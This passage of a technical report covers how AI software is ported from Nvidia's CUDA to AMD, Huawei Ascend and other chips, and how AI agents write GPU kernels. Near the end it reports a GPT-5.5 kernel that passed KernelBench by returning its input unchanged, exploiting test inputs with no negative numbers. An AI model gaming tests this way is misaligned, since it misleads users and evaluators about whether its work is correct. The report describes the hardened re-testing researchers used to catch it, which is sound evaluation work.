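Khronos introduced SYCL in 2014 to make this kind of programming easier. It uses ordinary C++ and keeps the kernels in the same file as the rest of the program. Intel adopted it for its GPUs and offers a tool that converts CUDA code to SYCL. Intel says the tool typically converts 90–95% of the code and marks what a programmer has to finish. Other compilers can build SYCL programs for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. But SYCL depends heavily on Intel, which sells few AI accelerators, so developers have little reason to write libraries for it.

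### Converting the source code

In 2015 AMD introduced HIP, a programming interface that closely copies CUDA's. A tool called hipify changes the names in CUDA source code, so `cudaMalloc`, which reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`, and calls to cuBLAS become calls to AMD's hipBLAS. The kernels often need no changes, because AMD's *C++ language extensions* defines the variables that identify each thread the same way CUDA does. PyTorch's build system converts much of its CUDA code this way for AMD, and a Python program that selects the device "cuda" will run on an AMD GPU.

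Conversion can fail where the chips differ. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, while AMD's data centre chips use groups of 64. HIP has a variable that holds the right number, but a kernel that assumes 32 may give wrong answers. Programmers also have to rewrite any code in Nvidia's assembly language and replace library functions that AMD lacks. A converted kernel also keeps the tile sizes that suited Nvidia's caches. This is partly why AMD's engineers had to write new kernels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though much of the surrounding software had long been available through HIP.

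Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, copies CUDA in the same way. Its MUSIFY tool replaces CUDA's names with those of its own platform, MUSA. Hygon bases its software on AMD's open-source stack. Both companies' accelerators are close enough to Nvidia's GPUs for conversion to work. As of 2026, this approach has gone the furthest of the three, since AMD's versions of PyTorch and vLLM rely on it. But each company still needs its own engineers to write fast libraries, and Moore Threads and Hygon are much smaller than AMD.

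### Running CUDA programs unchanged

SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, replaces Nvidia's compiler and compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD's GPUs without converting it first, so developers can keep one version of their code. When a program calls an Nvidia library, SCALE passes the call to an equivalent AMD library. It fails if AMD has no equivalent function, and it needs the program's source code. Spectral Compute released SCALE in 2024, and it remains a commercial product from a small company.

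ZLUDA, an open-source project by the programmer Andrzej Janik, runs CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without needing their source code. Most CUDA programs contain their kernels in PTX, the intermediate code that lets old programs run on new Nvidia GPUs. ZLUDA replaces Nvidia's driver library, and when a program loads a kernel, ZLUDA translates the PTX into AMD machine code and runs that. It can't translate a kernel that the developer shipped only as machine code for a particular Nvidia GPU, and Janik has to write a replacement for every driver and library function a program uses.

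ZLUDA's funding has been unreliable. Janik started it while working at Intel, which dropped it, and AMD then paid for it for two years before dropping it too. Janik published the code in 2024, but AMD later asked Janik to withdraw the part it had funded. Another company, which Janik didn't name, then paid for a rewrite aimed at AI programs. By the end of 2025 the new version could run llama.cpp, but supporting new models and libraries is a lot of work for such a small project.

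### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the tools' output for the purpose of "translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Nvidia added this clause to its online terms in 2021, but it attracted little attention until early 2024, when programmers noticed it in the toolkit's installed files.

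The clause covers compiled programs produced by Nvidia's tools but not source code that developers write themselves, so HIP, MUSIFY and SCALE appear to be unaffected. Moore Threads said in 2024 that its own tools were unaffected. ZLUDA is the obvious target because it reads compiled kernels.

It is less clear whether the clause binds ZLUDA's users. Anyone who installs the toolkit accepts the licence, and American courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering. But someone who only downloads a finished CUDA program may never have agreed to the licence. Nvidia also publishes the PTX specification, so translating PTX arguably involves no reverse engineering.

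European Union law allows a lawful user to decompile a program when that is necessary to make other software work with it, and it voids contract terms that remove this right. A court would have to decide whether running a CUDA program on a rival's chip qualifies. No court is known to have ruled on Nvidia's clause, but the risk of a lawsuit may still stop a large company from building a service on ZLUDA.

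Copying CUDA's function names raises a separate copyright question. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of function declarations from the Java programming language was fair use. The ruling helps AMD, Moore Threads and Huawei, although the court's reasoning depended partly on facts specific to that case.

### Why the chip's design matters

AMD and Moore Threads can copy CUDA closely because their chips also run thousands of threads. In a CUDA kernel, each thread loads the data it needs, and the GPU's caches keep copies of recently used data. The GPU also combines requests for neighbouring data while the program runs, so a kernel works even if its author gave little thought to where the data is stored.

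Huawei designed the Ascend chips differently. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of processing unit. A scalar unit handles decisions and addresses, a vector unit applies one instruction to many numbers at once (SIMD, or "single instruction, multiple data"), and a cube unit multiplies matrices. The program has to copy data from main memory to small on-chip buffers, compute, and copy the results back. Data in the buffers must line up with 32-byte boundaries, the length of eight ordinary four-byte numbers. To save time, the programmer overlaps the copying with the arithmetic and uses queues to keep the steps in order.

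In the Ascend 910B and 910C, the cube and vector units are in separate cores, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026). A kernel that multiplies two matrices and then applies a simple function to the result must coordinate both kinds of core. On an Nvidia GPU, the same threads use the tensor cores and the ordinary arithmetic units beside them. *Ascend to Science* (2026) matches corresponding parts of the two programming models and notes that Ascend's requires more explicit control over where work runs and how data moves.

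Li, Zhao and colleagues have nevertheless built a compiler, T2T, that translates CUDA kernels for Ascend (*From Threads to Tiles*). T2T first rewrites the threads as loops, with one pass for each thread. It then looks for two loops that it can replace with a single instruction for a rectangular tile of data. The step from one row of the tile to the next must be a multiple of 32 bytes.

One of the test kernels, which updates the weights of a small neural network, shows how this can fail. One of its loops moves through memory in steps of `hid` four-byte numbers, where `hid` is a value the program receives when it starts. That step is a multiple of 32 bytes only if `hid` is a multiple of eight, which the compiler can't know in advance, so T2T has to leave that loop alone and combine two others. A GPU doesn't have this problem because it handles the addresses as the program runs.

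All 65 AI kernels in the main test ran correctly on an Ascend 910B1. On average, they were 41% as efficient as the original CUDA versions on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, where efficiency is the share of a chip's peak performance that a kernel reaches. The two chips have almost the same memory bandwidth, so a kernel that spends most of its time reading memory would run at roughly 41% of the A100's speed.

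Results varied widely around the 41% average. Simple functions applied to every number, such as ReLU, reached about 70%, but pooling kernels, which pick out numbers at intervals the compiler can't predict, reached 1% or less. The average also excludes code that uses Nvidia's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in large AI models, including language models, because T2T can't translate it.

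### One kernel in three languages

Adding two lists of numbers, x and y, and storing the result in z is about the simplest kernel there is. In CUDA, it takes a few lines:

```
__global__ void add(const float *x, const float *y, float *z, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) z[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}

add<<<blocks, 256>>>(x, y, z, n);
```

CUDA groups threads into blocks. The first line of the kernel computes which number each thread should handle, and the second does the addition. The last line launches the kernel with 256 threads in each block.

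The HIP version of the kernel is the same, letter for letter. Only the surrounding program changes:

```
#include <cuda_runtime.h>   becomes   #include <hip/hip_runtime.h>
cudaMalloc(&x, bytes);      becomes   hipMalloc(&x, bytes);
```

In Ascend C, a programmer who uses the ordinary vector instructions has to write a different kernel. This is the main loop, without the setup:

```
for (int t = 0; t < tiles; t++) {
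    // Copy in
    auto x = inX.AllocTensor<float>();
    auto y = inY.AllocTensor<float>();
    DataCopy(x, xGlobal[t * tile], tile);
    DataCopy(y, yGlobal[t * tile], tile);
    inX.EnQue(x);
    inY.EnQue(y);

    // Compute
    x = inX.DeQue<float>();
    y = inY.DeQue<float>();
    auto z = outZ.AllocTensor<float>();
    Add(z, x, y, tile);
    outZ.EnQue(z);
    inX.FreeTensor(x);
    inY.FreeTensor(y);

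    // Copy out
    z = outZ.DeQue<float>();
    DataCopy(zGlobal[t * tile], z, tile);
    outZ.FreeTensor(z);
}
```

A single `Add` instruction handles a whole tile without threads, and the queues keep it from starting before the data arrives. Someone also has to choose the tile size. The 910B's vector buffer holds 192 kilobytes, so if x, y and z each get a third of it, a tile can have at most 16,384 numbers. Keeping two tiles of each in the buffer, so that one can load while the chip works on the other, halves this to 8,192. If the list doesn't divide evenly into groups of eight numbers, the last tile needs special handling to meet the 32-byte rule.

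The Huawei paper *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator for the company's Ascend chips as two programs. One runs on the host computer and decides how to divide the data, and the other runs on the chip. Renaming the functions in a CUDA kernel can't produce either program.

### Huawei's CUDA-like mode

Huawei has changed its chips to make this easier. Its Ascend 950 generation, which began with the 950PR in 2026, can also run SIMT threads. The trade press calls the accompanying software CANN Next, while Huawei calls it CANN 9.0.0 in its documents. Zuhair describes it in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers* as a near drop-in replacement for parts of CUDA. Developers write code in CUDA's style, and Huawei's compiler builds it for Ascend. The software does not translate finished CUDA programs as ZLUDA does.

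Huawei's SIMT programming model closely resembles CUDA's. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list about 700 SIMT functions and the same triple angle brackets that CUDA uses to launch a kernel. Huawei's *SIMT Built-In Keywords* uses CUDA's names for blocks and threads, including `blockIdx` and `threadIdx`. In the mode that Pan and colleagues call pure SIMT, a launch specifies the number of blocks, the threads per block, the on-chip memory and the queue, the same four settings as a CUDA launch. The CUDA addition kernel above should need very little change.

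The hardware supports this style too. According to Pan and colleagues, each vector core can run up to 2,048 threads, in warps of 32 like Nvidia's. The threads read main memory directly through a cache, so the programmer doesn't have to copy data in first. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip reads memory in 128-byte pieces, down from 512 bytes on earlier Ascends, so reading a single four-byte number now fetches 124 unneeded bytes instead of 508.

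A good deal of CUDA code still needs rewriting, most importantly the code for matrix multiplication. The SIMT threads run on the vector cores and cannot do the cube cores' work, so a CUDA kernel that uses tensor cores has to be rewritten as an Ascend C kernel for the cube cores or replaced with a call to Huawei's library.

Some restrictions come from unfinished software. The keyword `blockIdx` returns useful values in only one dimension, so a kernel that arranges its blocks in a two-dimensional grid, as many matrix kernels do, needs new index calculations. Huawei's *SIMD and SIMT Programming* describes a mixed mode that combines vector instructions and threads in one kernel, but lists some ways of reserving on-chip memory as features for later versions. Its sample program uses threads to collect scattered numbers, adds a constant to them with vector instructions, and then explicitly copies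 out the results.

Huawei's documents are also inconsistent about what the pure SIMT mode supports. Huawei's *Basics* warns that the SIMT functions don't work in it, whereas Pan and colleagues say they all do. The two may be describing different versions, but a developer porting a kernel would have to find out by trial and error. Older chips can't use the new style. Huawei's *asc_syncthreads* page lists that function, which makes threads wait for one another, as available on the Atlas 350, the card that carries the 950PR, but not on the Atlas A2 and A3.

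Pan and colleagues' system, which writes Ascend kernels automatically, uses SIMT only for operators that read scattered data, such as gathering entries from a table. For regular work like the addition above, it uses vector instructions, including a new kind on the 950 that keeps data in registers instead of writing it back to the buffer after each step. Huawei's engineers evidently don't expect CUDA-style code to be the fastest choice for most operators. A company that ports its kernels through SIMT may get them running quickly but still have to rewrite the important ones.

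The independent evidence is mostly about hardware. Shan and colleagues found in June that the 950's cube and vector cores can now run separate programs, whereas one previously had to direct the other. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) timed memory reads on a 950PR as they launched more blocks. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks, 182 with 56 and 391 with 64. The chip had 56 vector cores, so the last eight blocks probably had to wait for a second round. A CUDA program with a block count set to suit an Nvidia GPU would need retuning.

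Customers seem to like the change. Chinese technology companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large numbers. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), people with knowledge of the plans said the companies were much happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster. Because the chip improved in both respects at once, their interest doesn't show how much the compatibility mattered to them. Finding out how much existing code the new mode accepts would require running a large set of CUDA kernels on the 950, as Li and colleagues did on the 910B.

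### Imitation and dependence

Copying CUDA gives Huawei quick access to existing kernels and, perhaps more importantly, to people who already know how to write them. A programmer who has used CUDA for years can start on an Ascend 950 without learning queues and tiles. This matters most to researchers and smaller companies with unusual kernels that Huawei's engineers won't port. Large AI developers gain less because they can afford to write Ascend C and can also avoid CUDA by using kernel languages such as Triton and TileLang.

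Huawei risks always following Nvidia, as the makers of the ES computers followed IBM, though the comparison is only partly right. Nvidia has to keep old CUDA programs running for its own customers, so it can't easily change the basic features of threads, blocks and warps, and a rival can copy these once and keep them. The features that determine a new model's speed, such as tensor-core instructions, low-precision number formats and libraries, do change with each generation of chips. Huawei handles most of that work with its own cube cores and library, which don't depend on Nvidia's design.

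Supporting both styles means Huawei has to build, document and debug two ways of programming the same vector cores, and it plans to keep both until at least the Ascend 970 in late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers also face changes between generations of Huawei's chips. Huawei's *Ascend C* offers more than 200 functions that work on both the 950PR and its predecessors, along with a migration guide, but kernels have to use the newer register instructions to get the most out of the 950's vector cores.

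A company that keeps its kernels in CUDA's style can move to Huawei's 950 with less work, and it can return to Nvidia just as easily if Chinese officials and American export controls allow it. The option to return gives companies a reason to try Huawei's chip. Imitating CUDA therefore makes it easier for Huawei to win customers but harder to keep them, unless they also come to depend on kernels written for the cube cores.

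## Do shared frameworks and compilers make the chip interchangeable?

Copying CUDA mostly helps people who write kernels. Most AI developers write only PyTorch, so they could switch chips without changing their programs if every chip maker supplied good kernels for it. How close they are to that depends on how a new chip connects to PyTorch and how fast programs then run on it.

### How an outside chip plugs into PyTorch

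PyTorch's dispatcher uses a table with a row for each operator and a column for each kind of device. Every tensor (an array of numbers) carries labels called dispatch keys, one of which identifies the device that holds it. When a program multiplies two matrices during training, the dispatcher first calls code that records the step so that PyTorch can later work out how to correct the model. The dispatcher then calls the function listed in the table for matrix multiplication on that device.

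The code for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs is part of PyTorch itself. Other chip makers can fill in a spare column called PrivateUse1. The essential step takes a few lines of C++:

```
Tensor npu_matmul(const Tensor& a, const Tensor& b) {
    // reserve memory for the result, then launch the maker's kernel
}

TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(aten, PrivateUse1, m) {
    m.impl("mm", npu_matmul);
}
```

Here `aten` is PyTorch's built-in set of operators and `mm` its matrix multiplication, so any program that multiplies two matrices on this device will now use the maker's kernel. Developers can add new operators in the same way. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), a paper on generating Ascend kernels automatically, does this with a custom kernel for tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

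Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, fills the PrivateUse1 column with calls to CANN's kernels. PyTorch's developers counted more than 1,200 operators when they introduced version 2.0. An adapter doesn't need a kernel for every one, because PyTorch can break many operators into simpler ones, and the adapter can send others to the server's CPU. Both routes give the right answer, but the first runs several small kernels instead of one, and the second copies data off the chip and back.

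Keeping the adapter outside PyTorch's main code also has drawbacks. At a 2024 meetup in Shanghai, a Huawei engineer said that PyTorch's developers did not automatically test their changes on devices that rely on outside adapters, according to McMahon. An update can therefore break an adapter, and the fault may go unnoticed until a user runs into it. Each torch_npu release also goes with a particular PyTorch release, so a company that wants a newer PyTorch has to wait for Huawei to release a matching version. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of moving training programs from Nvidia to Ascend, paired PyTorch 2.7.1 with torch_npu 2.7.1. Huawei has had a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board since October 2023, but torch_npu was still a separate package in 2026.

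An adapter also can't help with packages that include their own CUDA kernels. Many models depend on one or two such packages, usually for a fast version of attention, the step that computes how much each token matters to the others.

### Porting Intern Lumina U2

*Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete port. The model, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, handles text, images, video and 3D objects. It has 16.9 billion parameters and uses about 1.4 billion of them for each token. The team trained the main version on 1,024 Ascend 910B chips and a reference version on 192 Nvidia GPUs. Two of the paper's authors work at Huawei.

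The first part of the port took one line, which imports torch_npu's `transfer_to_npu` module in every program before the model loads. The module redirects PyTorch's CUDA calls to the Ascend chip, so nobody had to replace "cuda" in the model's files.

The mixture-of-experts layers needed much more work. Each has 256 routed experts and sends every token to eight of them. On Nvidia's GPUs, a fused kernel written in Triton does this efficiently, but the team had to rebuild it from Huawei's functions. Their version sorts the tokens by expert, multiplies all the groups in one call, applies a simple function, multiplies again and puts the results back in order. Huawei's grouped multiplication had no backward pass, the calculation used to adjust the parameters during training, so the team wrote one from two further grouped multiplications.

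Attention was easier to run but easier to get wrong. A mask marks which tokens each token may look at. In PyTorch's convention, "true" means "look at this token", but in Huawei's attention function it means "ignore it". Passing the mask through unchanged would have made the model look only at the tokens it should ignore, with no error message. An option for sequences of different lengths ignored the mask, so the team avoided it. The model's image decoder relied on flash_attn, a package of CUDA attention kernels that doesn't exist for Ascend, so the team rebuilt that too.

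Serving the model was simpler on Ascend in one respect. The checkpoint stores all 256 experts of a layer as one block, which Huawei's grouped multiplication can use directly. To serve the model on Nvidia's GPUs, the team first had to split the block, which requires a second copy of the experts' parameters.

Both versions scored about 89 on the GenEval image-generation benchmark. The Ascend version was better at reading charts (86.2 against 81.2 on ChartQA) and worse at mathematics with images (68.0 against 70.4 on MathVista). It was also trained on 1.05 trillion tokens, compared with 650 billion for the Nvidia version, so comparing the scores can't reveal whether either platform introduced small errors. Still, the port was correct enough to train a competitive model from start to finish.

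Some teams change the model instead of rebuilding its kernels. *PanguMotion* (2026), which predicts the movement of road users for self-driving cars, used natten, a package whose attention looks only at nearby points. Because natten needed a GPU, the team switched to standard attention. They report that the resulting model, though not quite the same, ran about as quickly as the original.

### Running correctly and running fast

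A program has portable correctness if it gives the right answer on every chip, and portable speed if it also runs close to each chip's limit without anyone tuning it. PyTorch provides a good deal of portable correctness. Chen and colleagues measured how much portable speed is missing.

In a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. The competition's fiftieth record-setting program was ported to eight Ascend 910Cs. The port reached the required accuracy at the same training step as the original, so it was correct, but it took 563 seconds instead of 128.

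| Program | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, with torch.compile | 128 seconds |
| H100, without it | 338 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, first port | 563 seconds |

By default, PyTorch runs each operator as soon as the program reaches it, which is called eager execution. With torch.compile, it first records a sequence of operators. A compiler called TorchInductor then simplifies the sequence and combines neighbouring operators into fused kernels. Chen and colleagues could not get a working compiled version of the whole program on Ascend, so they used eager execution there.

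The 910C's peak speed is about 76% of the H100's, which by itself would make it 1.32 times slower. The whole gap then splits into three factors:

563 / 128 ≈ 2.64 × 1.32 × 1.27

The gap divides roughly into what torch.compile gains on the H100 (338 / 128), the difference in peak speed, and everything else, including less efficient kernels. By this division, the missing compiler accounts for more of the gap than the chip does. However, the same compiler might gain less on Ascend, and this program favours Nvidia because it had been tuned for the H100. On four other training jobs, the first Ascend port took 2.8 times as long on average.

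The compiler's contribution can be seen in the step where the model shifts half of the numbers in each attention head by one token. The old and new positions overlap, so running the step as written requires several separate copies. On Nvidia's GPUs, torch.compile rewrites the step to avoid the overlap and fuses it with neighbouring operations. An equivalent rewrite for Ascend cut the step from 2.6 milliseconds to 0.5. An AI agent that made many such changes reduced the whole run to about 283 seconds, half the original time but still more than twice Nvidia's.

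Larger models show the same pattern. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With the open-source settings, training ran at 11.67% of the chips' peak speed. The team raised that to 34.22% by splitting the model differently across chips, reducing the time spent waiting for CPUs and improving kernels.

### Compilers for more than one chip

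TorchInductor generates most of its GPU kernels in Triton, a kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021. A Triton programmer writes Python code that describes what happens to one tile of data. The compiler divides the work among threads and places the tile in memory. Triton itself supports Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, while Intel, Huawei and several other chip makers maintain versions for their own chips. A chip maker with a good Triton compiler can therefore run hand-written Triton kernels and has much of what it needs to support torch.compile.

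Google's compiler, XLA, works on whole models instead of single kernels. JAX, TensorFlow and PyTorch can translate a model into StableHLO, a fixed set of about a hundred operations, and XLA turns that into code for TPUs, GPUs or CPUs. Amazon's compiler for Trainium also accepts StableHLO. The translation is usually correct, but speed still depends on how well the model's matrices suit the chip, as the Ironwood tests showed.

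ONNX, which Meta and Microsoft introduced in 2017, is a file format for trained models. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascend through a version of the ONNX software that Huawei maintains. McMahon compares the format to a PDF. But some PyTorch operators don't export cleanly, and the format is little help with training.

MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, began at Google and is now part of the LLVM project. It lets each chip maker define its own intermediate code while reusing other people's tools for analysing and transforming programs. Triton and StableHLO use it, as does AscendNPU IR, an open layer for Huawei's chips. MLIR makes it easier to build a new compiler, but the chip maker still has to write the optimisations for its own hardware.

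TVM, from the University of Washington, separates what a kernel calculates from its schedule, which sets the order of the work, the tile sizes and the use of memory. Engineers can then try different schedules for different chips, or have software search for good ones. TVM's early users mostly wanted to run trained models on phones and other small devices.

Mojo is a Python-like language for writing both kernels and ordinary programs. It comes from Modular, whose co-founder Chris Lattner also started LLVM and MLIR. By late 2025 Mojo supported Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs, so it could help customers outside China leave CUDA but did little for Chinese chips.

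| Tool | What developers write | Main accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | Ordinary PyTorch | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs |
| Triton | Kernels in Python | Nvidia and AMD GPUs; others through their makers' versions |
| XLA | Models in JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch | TPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs |
| TVM | Models, or kernels with schedules | Phone chips and many GPUs |
| Mojo | Kernels and programs in Mojo | Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs |

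All of these tools reduce the number of times someone has to write a program, but each chip still needs people who know it well to write and tune the part of the compiler that produces its code.

### TileLang

TileLang leaves more decisions to the programmer than Triton does. A team at Peking University built it on TVM, and DeepSeek then developed it for its own models. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it recommended the TileLang versions of its kernels for research experiments, according to AMD. A year later, DeepSeek was using TileLang for most of the operators in V4's training.

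The core of a matrix multiplication for the 4,096 by 4,096 example looks like this:

```
with T.Kernel(32, 32, threads=128) as (col, row):
    a = T.alloc_shared((128, 64), "float16")
    b = T.alloc_shared((64, 128), "float16")
    c = T.alloc_fragment((128, 128), "float32")
    T.clear(c)
    for k in T.Pipelined(64, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(A[row * 128, k * 64], a)
        T.copy(B[k * 64, col * 128], b)
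        T.gemm(a, b, c)
    T.copy(c, C[row * 128, col * 128])
```

The first line starts 32 × 32 = 1,024 blocks of 128 threads, and each block computes a 128 × 128 square of C. The next lines reserve space for tiles of A and B in the fast memory that a block's threads share, and for the running total in the registers next to the arithmetic units. The loop goes through the matrices in 64 steps, and `T.Pipelined` overlaps them so the chip fetches the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones. *TileLang* (2025), the paper that introduced the language, describes this as separating the flow of data from the scheduling.

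The compiler translates `T.gemm` into tensor-core instructions for Nvidia GPUs, matrix instructions for AMD GPUs, and Ascend C matrix operations for Huawei's chips. It also works out how the threads divide each copy and when they must wait for one another. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that a complete kernel of this kind takes about 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in CUDA.

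This style suits Ascend better than CUDA's does, because a TileLang program already specifies the tiles and copies that an Ascend kernel needs, whereas T2T had to derive them from CUDA threads.

The same program may not be fast on every chip, however. The tile sizes, the 128 threads and the choice of memory in the example all suit a GPU, and another chip may need different ones. The TileLang project wrote a separate program for one of DeepSeek's attention kernels on AMD's MI300X, and says it matches AMD's hand-tuned assembly code. A team that knows TileLang can write for a new chip without learning a new language, but may still have to rewrite the kernel.

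According to 雷峰网, TileLang supports Nvidia's chips most completely. It also officially supports AMD and Apple GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950, while outside projects adapt it to chips from MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon.

### DeepSeek's release for Ascend

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published TileLang for Ascend, along with Ascend versions of five libraries that it had already released for Nvidia's GPUs. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, lists what they do:

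- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between chips for mixture-of-experts models.
- TileKernels contains routine vector and memory operations.
- FlashMLA provides the sparse attention that DeepSeek uses for long texts, in which each token looks at only some of the others.
- DeepSelect quickly picks out the data that a later step needs.

DeepSeek said that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a high-performance version on Ascend. That is a strong claim, since V4 is among the more complicated models to run and its sparse attention is hard to fit to Ascend. But the Ascend version may be a separately written kernel, so the same program may not run on both chips. The claim also covers only the TileLang operators DeepSeek uses in training. A laboratory with a different kind of model would have to write its own.

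DeepSeek also said that the libraries came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests (quoted by 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*). DeepSeek chose the tests, and the limit is the Ascend 950's, so a kernel could reach it and still be slower than an ordinary kernel on a faster Nvidia chip. The South Korean news site Wikitree noted in its headline that the release included no comparison with Nvidia. The best-known figures for TileLang's speed, which put it level with Nvidia's cuBLAS and ahead of Triton, come from the project itself and are for the H100.

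Fast kernels also don't guarantee a fast model. 雷峰网 reports that the operators TileLang focuses on do more than 90% of a large model's computation. Suppose these operators would take 90% of the running time if the whole model were well tuned. If they ran at full speed but the other operators ran at a tenth of theirs, the model would take 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as long as the well-tuned version.

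An operation's share of computation can also be a poor guide to its share of time. In the *SLAI T-Rex* profile of V4 Pro on Ascend 910Cs, sparse attention took about a quarter of the kernels' time, excluding communication, but the vector units were calculating for only about 9.5% of it. Most of that time went on moving and selecting data. FlashMLA addresses this problem, so it is perhaps the most valuable part of the release. DeepEP may matter less for training. In the same profile, communication between chips took 52% of the total time, but the traffic between experts that DeepEP handles accounted for only 7.6%. The rest of the communication would still depend on HCCL, where DeepSeek can't simply reuse code written for NCCL.

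雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek still does most of its training on Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027, and call the Ascend ecosystem already mature. They see the release as an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and engineers that make those chips useful. DeepSeek credited Huawei's team with close support, so the work is weak evidence of what a laboratory could do alone. But the libraries are open source, and any company that runs DeepSeek's models on the Ascend 950 can use these kernels instead of writing its own.

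### Plug-ins for serving and a stack for many chips

The serving engine vLLM, much like PyTorch, has an interface that lets chip makers add support for their own hardware. A chip maker publishes a separate Python package that registers itself with vLLM. When vLLM starts, it looks for these packages and, if one detects its chip in the computer, uses that package's code to manage memory, run attention and communicate between chips. Huawei's Ascend, Intel's Gaudi, IBM's Spyre and Google's TPUs all connect this way. Their makers can release improvements without waiting for vLLM's maintainers to approve them.

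They also have to keep up with vLLM. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes Huawei's plug-in, vLLM-Ascend, as a separate, fast-changing codebase that replaces large parts of vLLM. It has its own versions of models, attention kernels and low-precision arithmetic. Only some vLLM features work on Ascend, and which ones do changes from version to version. Customers see the same commands on both chips but can't assume that a setting that works on Nvidia will work on Ascend.

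Without a shared layer, each Chinese chip maker has to write its own kernels, adapters and plug-ins. FlagOS, an open-source project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, aims to provide one software stack for all of them. Its compiler, FlagTree, extends Triton to chips from about a dozen makers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon and Kunlunxin. FlagGems, a library of operators written in Triton, replaces PyTorch's usual kernels. FlagCX handles communication between chips, including those from different makers, and FlagScale runs training and serving jobs on top.

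FlagOS could save chipmakers a lot of work. If a dozen makers each wrote kernels for 300 operators, they would write 3,600 in total. With FlagOS, they could share 300 Triton kernels, and each would need only its own compiler back end. That may determine whether a small maker with few engineers can run a new model.

The shared kernels will seldom be the fastest, though. Triton's tiles and thread blocks suit Hygon's and Moore Threads' GPU-like chips fairly well, but not Ascend's separate cube and vector cores. A chipmaker trying to win a large customer will probably still write its own kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, and use FlagOS for the hundreds of operators that matter less.

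FlagOS could also make it easier for Chinese customers to switch from Huawei to another chipmaker, which would help smaller makers most. Huawei has the largest Chinese ecosystem, so it has the least reason to make its chips interchangeable with its rivals', just as Nvidia had little reason to improve OpenCL.

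## Can AI systems write the missing software?

FlagOS reduces the number of kernels each Chinese chip maker has to write, and AI could reduce the work of writing each one. Since 2025, researchers have built agents in which a language model writes a kernel, compiles it, runs it on the chip, reads the errors and timings, and tries again. If these agents worked as well on Ascend as on Nvidia's GPUs, both the one-off port and the yearly upkeep would take much less work.

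### CUDA kernels

The best-known test is KernelBench, in which a model has to write faster kernels for 250 pieces of PyTorch code without changing what they compute. A hundred tasks are single operators, a hundred are chains of operators that a good kernel would fuse, and fifty are whole neural networks. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the test, models beat PyTorch's eager mode on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By mid-2026, specialised agents had almost solved the operator chains. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three that got at least 98% of those tasks right on Nvidia's A100, with reported speedups of 2.7 to 3.6 times.

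Some kernels scored well without performing the required computation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. It passed, with a speedup of 374 times.

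Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the correctness tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Before comparing speeds, they also turned on PyTorch's use of tensor cores, which takes one line of code. GPT-5.5 still got 96–99% of the tasks right at each level, but its average speedup on an H200 fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because of the fairer baseline. This means its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's own.

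GPT-5.5 wrote those kernels without running them. Agents that can test their work do much better. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 26 tasks from production software such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention and gave each model up to 350 rounds of editing and testing on an Nvidia B200. The models wrote in Triton. In a second run, the models also received written guidance on the design of the expert's kernel, but not its code.

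| Model | Tasks correct without guidance | Speed relative to expert kernels, without guidance | Speed relative to expert kernels, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 26 | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 26 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 of 26 | 56% | 86% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 26 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 26 | 50% | 59% |

These are averages over all 26 tasks, with a fixed low score for each failure. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without help, and the expert kernels were about 40 times as fast as plain PyTorch. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the experts wrote for general use while the agents could tune for the 85 settings in the test.

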